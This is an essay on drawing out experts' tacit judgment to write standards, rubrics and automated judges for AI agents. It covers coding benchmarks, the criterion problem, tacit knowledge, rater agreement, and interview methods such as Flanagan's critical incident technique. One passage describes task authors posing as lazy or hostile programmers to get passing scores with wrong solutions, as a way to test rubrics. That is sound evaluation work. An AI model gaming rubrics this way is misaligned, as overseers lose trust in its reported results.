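# Eliciting tacit expert judgment to specify what good AI performance in a role means

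## What does it take to specify good performance in a role, and why can experts not simply write it down?

Elicitation is any structured way of drawing knowledge or standards out of a person who does a job well. Employers and industrial psychologists have long used it to hire, train and appraise people. It is now also useful for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps, because whoever puts an agent into a role needs a written account of good work in that role, both to instruct the agent and to check its work. The people best placed to give that account often cannot, because much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which a person can use in doing a task but cannot readily put into words.

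Software maintenance shows the difficulty on a small scale. A maintainer looks after a shared program and decides which proposed changes, or patches, go into it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, or set of test tasks, that the AI company Cognition built with maintainers. One task asks for a helper function that prints warnings, and for its use wherever the program issues a warning. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8, the model that scored best on the benchmark in June 2026, consistently sent the first line through the helper and printed the rest directly to the error output. Anyone running the program would see the right text, but the patch fails one of the criteria that would stop a merge, because the lines stay together only if the helper also prints to the error output. If someone later changes the helper to write warnings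 to a file, for example, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there.

The fault is easy to understand once someone has explained it, but explaining it takes a lot of work. An experienced reviewer may spot such a fault on first reading without having a rule that covers it. The maintainers who worked with Cognition spent more than 40 hours on each task, much of it on turning their judgment into criteria.

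Work that functions often falls short of what a maintainer wants. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the automated tests of a well-known coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing patches, even after METR allowed for noise in their decisions. Some patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The rate is better evidence of how much the tests left out than of how agents perform in late 2026, because the newest model in the sample was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents had one attempt each with no feedback.

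### Duties, standards and measures

People who specify a role tend to confuse a list of duties, a performance standard and a measure of that standard. A software maintainer's duties might include reviewing proposed changes, fixing faults and publishing new versions. Job analysis, the systematic study of what a job consists of and demands, produces lists of such duties, often with ratings of each task's frequency and importance. These lists don't distinguish a careless maintainer from an excellent one, because both have the same duties.

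A performance standard defines what counts as good, acceptable and bad work. The FrontierCode maintainers' standard is roughly that a patch must solve the problem, break nothing that worked before, change only what it needs to, include meaningful tests, and read like the rest of the code. A measure is a procedure for getting a result for a particular patch, such as running the tests, asking a reviewer for a verdict, or giving the patch a score out of 100.

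Most of the trouble comes from mistaking the measure for the standard, because the measure yields numbers. METR's maintainers show why a 60 percent score on a coding benchmark doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60 percent of a project's open issues. Outcomes can also mislead. The psychologist John P. Campbell distinguishes performance, which is what a worker does, from outcomes, which also depend on other things. For example, a bad patch may cause no trouble for years because nobody touches the code around it.

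### The criterion problem

Industrial psychologists use the term "criterion problem" for the difficulty of finding a measure that captures the performance one cares about. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from SIOP, the field's American professional society, defines a criterion as a standard or external measurement against which to evaluate something. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) borrows the psychologist Thorndike's idea of an "ultimate criterion", the complete final goal of selecting or training someone. Nobody can measure that goal directly, so every usable measure is an approximation, which can go wrong in two directions.

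A measure of performance can leave out part of good performance, which is called criterion deficiency, or include something irrelevant to it, which is called criterion contamination. Grades from military training courses have both problems. Because they are based largely on written tests, they leave out how well trainees handle equipment and give verbal ability more weight than it has in the job.

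Automated tests of code have the same two faults. They are deficient when they check whether the program behaves correctly but not whether anyone could maintain it. They are contaminated when they reject a sound solution because it names a function or words an error message differently. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* attributes some of this to the tests' origin, since programmers wrote them to validate one specific change and they can be too strict for other correct solutions.

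SIOP also lists two other biases, adapted from a 1950 paper by Brogden and Taylor. The first is distortion, which means giving the right elements the wrong weights. The second is unequal scale units, as when the step from 3 to 4 represents a much larger difference in performance than the step from 2 to 3. Both matter for any scheme that adds up points.

A test that predicts success in training may not predict performance on the job, as the National Research Council's account of pilot selection in the Second World War shows. The US Army Air Force picked trainee pilots with a battery of psychological tests. To check the tests, its psychologists sent 1,311 applicants into training whatever their scores. The tests predicted success in training very well, since every trainee in the lowest of nine score bands failed to finish, compared with 23.9 percent in the highest. A group of Navy psychologists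 under Captain John Jenkins then examined whether such tests picked out good combat pilots. They asked 2,872 experienced pilots in the Pacific to name two men they would gladly fly with and two they would not want on their wing. None of the tests devised to predict success in training predicted those nominations to any marked degree, and the Army's own measures of combat performance led to the same conclusion.

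Part of that failure may be statistical. The men with the worst scores never reached combat, and a narrow spread of scores makes relationships harder to detect. Comrades' nominations can reflect liking as well as skill. But neither point justifies assuming that success in training could stand in for success in combat. Jenkins concluded that developing the criterion may take as much technical work as developing the tests, and the same holds for a benchmark used to decide whether an agent is fit for a role.

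### Why the knowledge stays unsaid

Asking good performers for the standard falls short because they may be unable to explain what they know how to do. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the classic account of this problem. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) makes the argument that Polanyi's later book *The Tacit Dimension* summarizes as "We can know more than we can tell." The argument starts from ordinary skills such as cycling. A cyclist knows how to keep balance but may have no idea, or a wrong idea, of how it works.

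Polanyi's explanation is that a person attends to one thing by relying on others. A cyclist attends to the ride while relying on many small muscular corrections, and a doctor attends to the disease while relying on a pattern of signs. People can report what they attend to, but they know what they rely on only through its contribution to the whole. Turning their attention to it spoils the performance, as when a player looks at the bat and misses the ball.

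Recognition is also tacit, so the problem affects judging work as well as doing it. Polanyi points out that almost any description of a person's face would fit millions of other people, though an acquaintance could tell that person from all of them at a glance. British police at the time had a slide file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the picture was only one clue among others. A list of criteria for good work can fail in the same way, because every item on it may be true of both an excellent report and many dull ones.

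Polanyi accepted that analysis can help people learn a skill. Motion studies can identify some of its movements, and a learner may gain from putting them back together. But the learner still has to find the knack of combining them. In Polanyi's view, teaching succeeds only because an intelligent pupil bridges the gap that the teacher's words leave. It is less clear how wide that gap must be. As *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* observes, Polanyi's slogan does not settle whether the knowledge is untellable at a given moment or forever. The answer largely determines how much someone can hope to learn by interviewing experts.

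### What an interview could reach

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, according to why it stays unsaid. He stresses that real skills usually mix them.

Relational tacit knowledge could be stated but has not been, because someone is keeping it secret or does not realize that the listener needs it. Interviews can draw out most of it, a bit at a time. There is plenty to draw out, because experts tend to omit steps when they describe their own procedures. *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a data visualization expert who uses dashed lines for variables whose simulated values have not yet settled. The paper classes this as a tacit principle that resists reduction to simple rules, but it looks relational in Collins's terms, because the expert stated it in an interview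 and it went into an agent's instructions.

Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, objects that such knowledge is not tacit for anybody, because one person knows it explicitly and the other does not know it. The objection is fair as philosophy, but it changes little for an interviewer, who cannot tell in advance which of the things an expert has left unsaid the expert could explain if asked a good question.

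Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body and brain, like a cyclist's balance or a typist's finger movements. Collins thinks science can make it explicit, and cites Polanyi's formula for cycling, in which the radius of the corrective turn should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance (r ∝ v²/α). No human rides by that formula, though a robot might. It follows from the mechanics of a turning bicycle, and questioning a rider who knew only how to ride would not have revealed it. An interview can recover some of the cues an expert notices, meaning the pieces of information that feed a judgment, but it reveals little about how the expert combines them.

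Collective tacit knowledge is held by a community. Collins's example is a master baker. Machines can take over much of the work, but the society that eats the bread judges how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. What counts as "idiomatic" code is likewise a community's judgment. An interview can record how one member would judge the interviewer's cases today, but it can't supply the ability to keep up as the community changes its mind, which METR expects may happen as agents write and review more open-source code.

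Collins holds that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee". This is the most disputed part of the scheme. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) argues that Collins confuses the collective with the social, since the evidence shows people learning from one another, which does not require the group to know anything beyond what its members know. Taber suggests that if people can pick up the cues for what is fitting in a context, someone could in principle codify them. If these critics are right, interviews with enough members of a community would reveal more than Collins allows. Language models also offer a way around explicit statement, because they learn from a vast written record of how communities work. FrontierCode relies on this when it gives an agent the codebase and leaves it to infer what the maintainer wants.

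Interviews also cannot uncover what experts do without knowing that it matters. In Collins's early research on laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser, no scientist succeeded using written sources alone. Some who succeeded had copied a design with a short lead at the top, without knowing that the lead's electrical properties mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether this counts as knowledge at all, since nobody knew it. Either way, an expert may owe good results to a habit whose importance they have never suspected, and only comparing successful and unsuccessful work would reveal it.

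### Telling an agent what to do, and judging what it did

A written standard can instruct an agent or evaluate its work, and a text that does one well may do the other badly. Agent instructions are written guidance on how to do the work. In *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs*, the researchers turned what experts told them into program code and guidelines in the system prompt. The code handles rules that a computer can follow exactly, such as checking that a simulation has settled before analyzing it. The system prompt is the standing text that a model receives before any task.

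Evaluators usually score work against a rubric, a list of criteria that are often weighted. In Lu and colleagues' rubrics, some criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it satisfies. Ordinary tests decide some criteria, while an automated judge, an AI model that reads work and scores it against a rubric or standard, assesses qualities such as readability.

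An instruction can leave some details for the reader to work out. "Follow the conventions of this codebase" may be enough for a capable agent, which can read the code to learn what Polanyi's gap leaves unstated. As a rubric item, the same sentence leaves the judge to work out what the conventions are and whether the work follows them. A rubric must also handle work done in bad faith. Cognition had its task authors play a lazy or hostile programmer and try to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution, which exposes deficiency (missing requirements). They also wrote valid solutions that differed from the expected one to see whether the rubric wrongly failed them, which exposes contamination (irrelevant requirements).

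Unlike instructors, human evaluators can use their expertise without explaining it. A software maintainer, for example, can reject a patch on sight and explain why later or not at all. Experts can also identify situations that show their skill without describing the skill itself. For *From Junior to Senior* (2026), senior software engineers ranked possible tasks by how well each would display the tacit knowledge that separates them from juniors. The researchers chose a debugging task, which four engineers rated 4 for importance and one rated 5. Critical incident interviews, which collect events where someone's action clearly helped or harmed the work, rely on the same ability. Automating the judge removes much of this advantage, because someone has to specify, in words or by examples, what the expert sees.

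Giving the agent the rubric changes what a test measures. In the warning-message task, the agent's guidelines cover testing, formatting and which version of the code to start from, but they do not mention multi-line warnings. A company using the agent for real work would benefit from adding a rule about them. But a tester who adds that rule learns only whether the agent can follow it, not whether the agent would have noticed the problem unprompted.

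### Whether two experts see the same thing

A standard that relies on experts recognizing good work is only as reliable as their agreement with one another. Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which independent raters give the same work the same rating, usually corrected for chance. Researchers have worried for decades about agreement between supervisors who rate employees. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* describes the central doubt as whether a second rater's scores would track the first's. The National Research Council found that redesigned rating forms and better rater training had not made ratings dramatically more precise.

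Maintainers also differ in their judgments. METR mixed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged into the patches for review, and its maintainers accepted about 68 percent of them. Some of the refusals may come from the setup, because the maintainers were working on old issues without their usual automated checks. METR used the 68 percent as a baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34 percent of the time would be at 50 percent of the human level.

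Raw percentages of agreement flatter raters when most of the work is acceptable. Suppose two experts each rate 100 outputs from an agent as pass or fail:

| | Expert B passes | Expert B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert A passes** | 85 | 5 |
| **Expert A fails** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, a raw agreement of 0.90. But each expert passes 90 outputs. If they had dealt out those verdicts at random, both would pass a given output with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.82. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually fill:

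κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

Kappa is modest because the experts often disagreed about which work was bad. Of the 15 outputs that at least one expert failed, they agreed on only five. These outputs matter most to a company that wants to stop bad work from reaching customers. Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad work. If the experts had agreed on 45 passes and 45 failures and disagreed on the other ten, with each expert failing five of them, raw agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would drop to 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the underlying counts.

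Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement and can handle any number of raters, missing ratings, and scales on which some disagreements are larger than others. The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in numerical scores comes from differences between the pieces of work rather than from the raters and error.

High agreement between experts does not make a standard valid, since two supervisors who both favor the same employee will agree and both be wrong. But low agreement limits how closely an automated judge can be expected to match an expert. If two experts agree at a kappa of 0.44, a judge that reaches 0.44 with one of them on the same outputs agrees with that expert as well as the other expert does.

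## How do critical incident interviews find what separates good from poor performers?

In a critical incident interview, the interviewer asks people who know a job to describe particular occasions when someone helped or harmed the work, not to give their opinion of what makes a good performer. The analyst works that out afterwards from what the helpful actions have in common and what the harmful ones have in common. The psychologist John C. Flanagan developed the method while running the Aviation Psychology Program, which produced the US Army Air Forces' tests for trainee pilots in the Second World War.

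### From traits to incidents

Trait lists were the usual way to describe a good flyer. The Army Air Forces' *Psychological Traits of Successful Pilots* (1943) has sections on good judgment, foresight, and quick and accurate observation, traits that apply equally to a surgeon or a bus driver. In *The Aviation Psychology Program in the Army Air Forces*, Flanagan (1948) complained that statements of job requirements were too often "lists of all the desirable traits of human beings", which gave practically no help in selecting or training people. Detailed job descriptions were little better, because they produced long lists of requirements without showing which ones mattered.

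Asking the aircrew for their opinions did not solve the problem because, according to Flanagan, people who do a job often don't know whether their own difficulties are typical, attribute differences in proficiency to motivation, and repeat stereotypes they have picked up in conversation. Supervisors were a better source. More than 300 officers rated the importance of 20 traits for combat jobs, and officers in different theaters of war agreed fairly well, though psychologists had helped them by defining each trait with samples of test material. Ratings based on general impressions instead of systematic observation had practically no value.

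The first incident studies relied on written records, according to *John C. Flanagan's Contributions Within and Beyond I-O Psychology* (Cucina and Bowling, 2016). After nearly 1,000 pilots failed training in less than a year, a member of Flanagan's staff read the proceedings of the boards that removed them, looking for specific behaviors behind the failures. A second study examined reports of bombing missions for the reasons raids had failed. But Flanagan found that such records were often untrustworthy without first-hand reports.

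For a study of combat leadership, psychologists asked men to describe an incident that had confirmed their belief in an outstanding commander, or one that had convinced them they couldn't trust a commander. Flanagan reasoned that if the men had been asked for the qualities of a good leader, they would have drawn on stereotypes they had learned to accept. A report of an incident at least starts from something the witness saw, though Flanagan admitted that stereotypes can distort it too. The men also had good reason to pay attention, because their survival depended on their leaders.

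Flanagan wanted to get a list of critical requirements from these reports, meaning those that had, in a significant number of instances, made the difference between success and failure in an important part of the job. A psychologist could then build a measure of performance from them, or translate them into aptitudes to look for in recruits.

### The five steps

Flanagan (1954), in *The critical incident technique*, turned this practice into a five-step procedure: settling the aim of the activity, planning the observations, collecting incidents, analyzing them, and reporting the results.

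Defining the aim comes first because an action can help or harm only in relation to some purpose. Woolsey (1986), in *The Critical Incident Technique*, calls this one of the more difficult steps and mentions a study of grief counseling in which experts disagreed about whether counselors should aim for "recovery" or "progress". Interviews can't settle such a disagreement because, as Flanagan had already concluded from the wartime work, success can't be defined empirically when the definition involves value judgments. A software company that wants its support staff to close requests quickly will collect different incidents from one that wants customers never to write twice about the same fault.

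When planning the interviews, the researcher decides who will report, whom they will report on, and what counts as an incident. Flanagan defines an incident as an observable activity that is complete enough in itself to support inferences and predictions about the person performing it (excerpted in Spencer-Oatey, 2013, *Critical Incidents*). An incident is critical if the purpose of the act is clear to the observer and its consequences are definite (Byrne, 2001, *Critical incident technique as a qualitative research method*). Flanagan also confined the method to "extreme behavior, either outstandingly effective or ineffective", reasoning that people can identify extreme incidents more accurately than nearly average ones.

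Interviewers collect incidents with plain questions. Flanagan's sample form, which Cucina and Bowling quote, has questions about the general circumstances leading up to the incident, what the person did that was so helpful, and why it helped to get the group's job done. Stitt-Gohdes, Lambrecht and Redmann, in *The Critical-Incident Technique In Job Behavior Research*, add a question about whether the consequences were under the employee's control. Small changes in wording matter because respondents use the question to decide what to report. When Woolsey asked people about "your best friend" in a friendship study, some men were irritated because they had no single best friend, so Woolsey changed the question to ask about a close friend.

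Much of the interviewer's work is getting people to replace generalities with specific examples. *Using the Enhanced Critical Incident Technique in Counselling Psychology Research* (Butterfield, Borgen and colleagues, 2009) describes a version of the method in which a remark such as "it helped that my colleagues were supportive" doesn't count until the person gives an example and explains why the support mattered. A software maintainer might begin by saying that good reviewers pay attention to detail. When asked for a specific occasion, the maintainer might recall a colleague who refused a small speed improvement because it changed the order in which the program wrote its records, and another team's software relied on that order. The second answer contains something a company could teach or check, but it doesn't explain how the colleague came to think of the other team. Interviewers using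 the critical decision method, a later technique, explore that kind of question by going over one incident several times.

Under Flanagan's rule, researchers decide when to stop by counting incidents rather than people. As Woolsey reports it, the researcher keeps a running tally of new critical behaviors and can stop when another 100 incidents add only two or three. That may take as few as 100 incidents or as many as 2,000 to 4,000, depending on the complexity of the activity. Woolsey planned to interview 80 people and stopped at 70. Some early applications were small by this standard. The medical project in *The "Critical Incidents" Technique Applied to Medical Education* had 223 usable incidents from 24 physicians. Meeting the rule shows only that these people have little more to add in answer to this question, and the researcher will still miss any behavior that nobody thinks to mention.

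The analyst then sorts similar incidents into groups and names the groups. Flanagan conceded that this takes "insight, experience, and judgment" and is unavoidably subjective. Woolsey's first categories were not distinct enough, so she started again with more information about the context of each incident. The categories also depend on their intended use, so those for training new staff may differ from those for classifying jobs. The analyst also has to choose how general the categories should be. "Checks the effect of a change on other teams" is more useful to a reviewer than "shows foresight", but a list at that level of detail can run to dozens of items.

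### Turning incidents into a rating scale

A rater with only a list of critical behaviors doesn't know how to score a particular worker. Patricia Cain Smith and Lorne Kendall published a solution in 1963, based on work with head nurses who had to rate the nurses under them. Psychologists now call it a behaviorally anchored rating scale. The points on the scale are marked with examples of behavior instead of words such as "good" or "average".

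Smith and Kendall had groups of head nurses name the qualities on which nurses differ and define high, acceptable and low performance on each in their own words. The nurses then wrote examples of behavior to illustrate those levels. The researchers reworded the examples as expectations, so that a rater would judge whether a nurse "could be expected to" act that way, even if the rater hadn't seen that exact act.

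The next step was retranslation, named after the practice of checking a translation by having someone else translate it back. A second group of head nurses received the dimensions and the examples, without knowing which example belonged to which dimension, and sorted each example into the dimension it seemed to illustrate. The researchers dropped examples that the group did not sort into their original dimension, and dimensions whose examples the group spread across several others. Later users of the method have usually kept an example if enough of the second group matched it to its original dimension, with the cutoff set somewhere between half and four fifths.

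Suppose 20 maintainers sort three incidents about software patches, and the researcher requires 70 percent agreement. The figures are invented, and an asterisk marks the dimension for which the first group wrote the incident:

| Incident | Solves the problem | Changes only what it needs to | Fits the codebase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed forty variables while fixing a one-line fault | 1 | 18* | 1 |
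| Copied an existing function instead of calling it | 1 | 7 | 12* |
| Added a test that passes whether or not the fault is present | 9* | 2 | 9 |

Only the first incident is kept, with 90 percent agreement. The second falls short at 60 percent, perhaps because copying a function both adds unnecessary code and ignores how the project does things. The third is more informative because the maintainers may all agree that a useless test is bad, but the scheme has no dimension for testing. Deleting the incident without adding that dimension would leave out part of the standard.

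Judges then rate how good or bad each remaining example is. An example is also discarded if its ratings vary widely, because the judges agree on what it is about but not on how good or bad it is. The rest are placed on the scale at their average ratings.

Behavioral scales take a lot of work to develop, but they do not always produce better ratings than simpler scales. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* describes a test in which raters in a new setting used both Smith and Kendall's behavioral format and a simpler numerical scale. Raters agreed slightly more and were slightly more confident in their ratings when they used the behavioral scale. But they were significantly less lenient and better at telling one person's performance from another's with the simpler scale. This was probably because they had not helped develop the behavioral scale and some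 of its examples did not suit their workplace. A standard written by one team may therefore lose much of its value when another team uses it.

Vivid examples can also distort a rating. In *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, 180 people watched videotaped lectures and rated them on scales whose examples matched something the lecturer had done but was not representative of the whole performance. The ratings moved toward the example. This happened whether people read the scale before or after watching, which suggests that the example affected what they recalled more than what they noticed. *Do behavioral observation scales measure observation?* raises a related problem for scales on which raters record only how often a person did something. Research on memory suggests that people use their overall judgments of a person to reconstruct what that person did, so a rater who fills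 in such a scale from memory may rely on the general impressions that Flanagan wanted to avoid.

### Comparing outstanding and typical performers

Flanagan's method compares good and bad actions, whoever performed them, while the psychologist David McClelland compared people. In *Identifying Competencies with Behavioral-Event Interviews*, McClelland (1998) starts from the observation that people agree more readily on who is outstanding than on why. Researchers therefore ask knowledgeable judges to nominate the outstanding performers in a job, then interview those performers and "typical" colleagues who received fewer nominations or none. Each person describes six episodes at work, three that went well and three that went badly, including what they said, thought, felt and did. To prevent bias, none of the interviewees, interviewers or transcript coders know who is in which group.

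Coders score the transcripts for competencies, which are defined clusters of behavior. For "Impact and Influence", for example, a single action to persuade someone scores low, two or more actions score higher, and complex strategies such as building a coalition score higher still. Trained coders agree about 74 to 80 percent of the time. The researchers keep the competencies that distinguish the two groups and rewrite definitions so that they distinguish better.

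Across studies in more than 30 organizations, outstanding performers scored higher than typical ones on Impact and Influence in 67 percent of 64 comparisons when coders counted how often it appeared, and on Achievement Orientation in 66 percent. Flexibility separated the groups in only 26 percent. With McClelland's lenient threshold, chance alone would produce a difference in about 10 percent. These figures are weaker than they look, because half of the comparisons involved 12 people or fewer, and rewriting a definition to fit so few interviews can pick up accidental patterns. The typical performers also generally ranked just below the outstanding group, in roughly the top quarter of executives, so the design shows what separates excellent managers from fairly good ones but reveals little about poor ones.

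McClelland recognized that nominations are opinions and that small samples can mislead, so he looked for harder evidence at a large food and beverage company, where each executive's annual bonus depended on meeting goals set at the start of the year. A conventional statistical model, which added up weighted competency scores, predicted bonuses poorly outside the sample it was fitted to. Its scores correlated with bonuses at 0.52 in the first sample but at a nonsignificant 0.24 in a second sample of 42. A model fitted to the second sample reached 0.58 there but only 0.08 in the first.

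He replaced it with a rule based on thresholds. On Impact and Influence, for instance, 55 percent of outstanding executives but only 20 percent of typical ones mentioned the behavior eight or more times, while differences below eight told him little. An executive passed the rule by reaching the threshold on at least one of three competencies to do with individual initiative, at least one to do with working through the organization, and at least six of twelve overall. The table gives the share of executives who then received a bonus in the top third:

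| Sample | Passed the rule | Did not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Executives from whom McClelland derived the rule | 100% of 12 | 29% of 17 |
| New sample, same bonus year | 65% of 17 | 20% of 25 |
| Third sample, 1994 bonuses | 71% of 14 | 27% of 11 |
| Newly hired executives, 1995 bonuses | 47% of 17 | 22% of 27 |

The perfect score in the first row means little, because McClelland chose the thresholds to fit those executives. The second and third rows are much better evidence, because the rule also worked on people whose data he had not used to make it. The last row is the fairest test of prediction, because the company interviewed these people before they had done the job. The gap there is smaller and is significant only on a one-sided test. McClelland suggests that it shrank because the company used lower thresholds for new hires.

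Other results from the company are harder to interpret. Of 35 executives hired in the usual way in 1992, 17 had left within about two years, compared with 2 of 32 hired with the help of the interviews. But the new system also gave executives feedback and coaching, and the company did not randomly assign executives to the old or new system. McBer & Company, a consulting firm which McClelland had helped found, supplied data for the research, and many of the firm's own studies remained unpublished.

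Flanagan warned in 1948 about comparing superior and inferior workers after the fact, because a trait that accompanies failure may be a result of the failure. Similarly, an executive who has had a good year may simply have better stories to tell. McClelland checked for this and found no significant effect of the previous year's bonus. However, one of his two checks compared only 28 people and could easily have missed a real effect. In that check, the previous year's bonus averaged 56.1 for those who passed the rule and 50.6 for those who did not, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10.

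McClelland's results suggest that panels of experts cannot fully replace the interviews. In a typical case, the interviews identified ten competencies that distinguished outstanding from typical sales managers. Experts asked what the job required named seven of the ten and added two that the interviews did not support. They also got the critical level right for only three of the seven competencies that best separated the groups. Counting these differences as expert errors assumes that the interviews were right wherever the two disagreed, which the bonus data support only in part. Still, the results fit Flanagan's experience that opinions about a job capture some of what matters but are poor guides to how much of it is needed.

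### What people remember, and what they take credit for

Most incidents come from memory. Woolsey advises that recency matters most when people report on others or on events that were less important to them. Flanagan held that researchers can take an account as accurate if its details are full and precise. This test helps filter out vague reports, but people can be precise and wrong. Norman and colleagues, whose work on nursing Byrne discusses, found that participants' accounts often drew on several experiences rather than one clearly marked event.

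It helps to record incidents soon after they happen. When Flanagan took the method to General Motors, foremen noted incidents about their workers every day, and a field experiment confirmed that they recorded more incidents this way. During the war, student gunners had filled in a checklist after each practice mission, marking, for example, whether they had turned toward the target too late or too sharply.

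Recording incidents quickly does not stop people from flattering themselves. The best-known case is *The Motivation to Work* (1959), for which Frederick Herzberg, Bernard Mausner and Barbara Snyderman asked about 200 engineers and accountants to describe times when they had felt exceptionally good or bad about their jobs. The good times mostly involved achievement, recognition and the work itself, while the bad times mostly involved company policy, supervision and working conditions. Herzberg concluded that satisfaction and dissatisfaction have separate causes and are not opposites, so better pay or supervision can make people less unhappy without motivating them. This two-factor theory became one of the most influential ideas in management.

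In 1964 the psychologist Victor Vroom offered a simpler explanation of Herzberg's findings. People like to credit their successes to their own efforts and blame their failures on their surroundings, so they talk about achievement when asked about good times and about the company when asked about bad ones. They would do this even if achievement and company policy affected satisfaction and dissatisfaction equally. If Vroom was right, the pattern should weaken with other methods, such as having everyone rate every factor. Robert House and Lawrence Wigdor reviewed the evidence in 1967 and found that the same factor could cause satisfaction in one sample and dissatisfaction in another. David Whitsett and Erik Winslow defended Herzberg that year, arguing that the critics had misread the theory and tested it with weak measures.

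Other methods failed to reproduce the finding, which is reason enough to doubt a theory built on one kind of interview. It doesn't prove that self-flattery produced the finding, since questionnaires have biases too. In a study of performance, self-flattery would lead people to credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on bad luck and difficult colleagues. Flanagan's program partly avoided this by collecting reports from subordinates about superiors, from supervisors about subordinates, and from people working side by side. Witnesses have less reason to protect the person they describe, though they can't report that person's thoughts.

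McClelland's comparison protects against self-flattery in a different way, because the bias cancels out if outstanding and typical executives flatter themselves equally. It doesn't cancel out if outstanding executives are better at presenting themselves, which seems quite possible for a competency like Impact and Influence. McClelland showed that longer interviews did not produce higher scores (the average correlation was 0.06 for frequency scores), so talkativeness doesn't explain the outstanding executives' higher scores, but skilled storytelling still could.

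### Routine work and the reliability of job analysis

Flanagan's method gives a poor picture of ordinary work because it keeps only extreme incidents. Stitt-Gohdes and colleagues regard it as suitable for jobs with a flexible or undefinable number of correct ways to behave, but not for every job. The usual alternative is a task inventory, which tries to list every task. The National Academies' *The Development of Job Performance Measures* describes an Air Force questionnaire for jet engine mechanics with 559 items about tasks, from removing engines to cutting stencils. Incident interviews would probably miss a routine task like cutting stencils, because hardly anyone would find it memorable enough to mention.

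An inventory depends on people's ratings of how often they do each task and how important it is. In 2003 Erich Dierdorff and Mark Wilson combined 299 reliability estimates for such ratings from 46 studies. Raters agreed more about specific tasks than about broad activities, and more about frequency and importance than about difficulty or time spent. People doing the job gave less reliable ratings than professional analysts or technical experts. These results support Flanagan's preference for specific acts and his doubt that doing a job makes someone an authority on its requirements.

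Ratings can be reliable and still all be wrong in the same direction. In 1997, Frederick Morgeson and Michael Campion listed 16 possible social and cognitive sources of inaccuracy in job analysis. People in a group may conform or leave the effort to others, and people who think a rating affects their standing may exaggerate how demanding the job is. Raters may also be careless, have too little or too much information, or let an overall impression of the job decide every answer. Several of these, such as conformity, could increase agreement while reducing accuracy. Morgeson and Campion drew much of their list from research on other kinds of judgment, so it is more useful for deciding where to look for errors in job analysis than for estimating their size.

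Juan Sanchez and Edward Levine replied in 2000 that accuracy is the wrong test, because there is no true description of a job to compare the ratings with. They proposed judging a job analysis by its consequences, such as whether it leads to better selection or training. Robert Harvey and Mark Wilson objected that much of a job can be observed, so a statement about it can be false. Both sides have a point, because whether a mechanic removes engines is a matter of fact, but whether that task belongs to the essence of the job is less so. The National Academies observe that a job "is not a fact of nature to be stumbled upon and classified". For a performance standard, the consequence that matters is whether people who meet it do better work, which McClelland tried to test with the bonuses.

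### What every worker can do

Even if every incident were reported honestly and accurately, the interviews would miss what all workers do well, which is a large part of good performance. Flanagan counted a requirement as critical only if it made the difference between success and failure, and McClelland's researchers kept a competency only if outstanding performers showed more of it than typical ones.

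A contrast study looks for behaviors that are much more common among outstanding workers than among typical ones. Something that everyone does shows no difference between the groups, just like something that nobody does, so it drops out of the results even if the work would fail without it. Head nurses don't report that a nurse remembered which patient she was treating, and maintainers don't praise a colleague for reading the bug report before fixing the bug.

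Leaving out the competence that good and poor performers share does little harm when the standard is for people, because new recruits already have it. The omission matters when the worker may not, as with an AI agent. Incidents record a shared competence only when it lapses, such as when an exhausted nurse confuses two patients, and such lapses are rare. If a lapse appears in one of every 10,000 incidents, a study that collects 4,000, the top of Flanagan's range, has about a 67 percent chance of missing it ((1 − 0.0001)^4000).

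## How does cognitive task analysis recover the judgment behind an action?

An incident report may record that a fire commander ordered everyone out of a building but not what the commander saw that made the order necessary. Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a family of methods for uncovering the judgment behind such a decision. The analyst asks which cues the expert noticed and what those cues seemed to mean, what the expert expected to happen next, which other actions were possible, and what a less experienced person would have missed. CTA uses incidents mainly to learn how the expert was thinking, whereas Flanagan collected them to classify the behavior they contained.

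The best-known form of CTA is the critical decision method (CDM), in which an interviewer takes an expert through one real incident several times. According to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed it in the 1980s during a project for the US Army Research Institute. They were studying fireground commanders, who direct firefighting at the scene.

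### How experienced commanders decide

Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, found that experts in field settings rarely reported considering more than one option. Instead, they recognized a situation as a familiar type, so they knew which goals were achievable, which cues to watch, what to expect and how people usually respond. Klein's group called this recognition-primed decision making. Decision theorists, by contrast, traditionally advise people to list every option, estimate the value and probability of each outcome, and choose the option with the highest expected value.

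In the simplest version, the expert recognizes the situation and acts. A commander sees that a fire in a laundry chute has spread through the top floor of an apartment building and calls a second alarm. With a little more time, the expert may first imagine carrying out the action. The leader of a rescue team, for example, ran through the plan mentally once or twice before giving the order.

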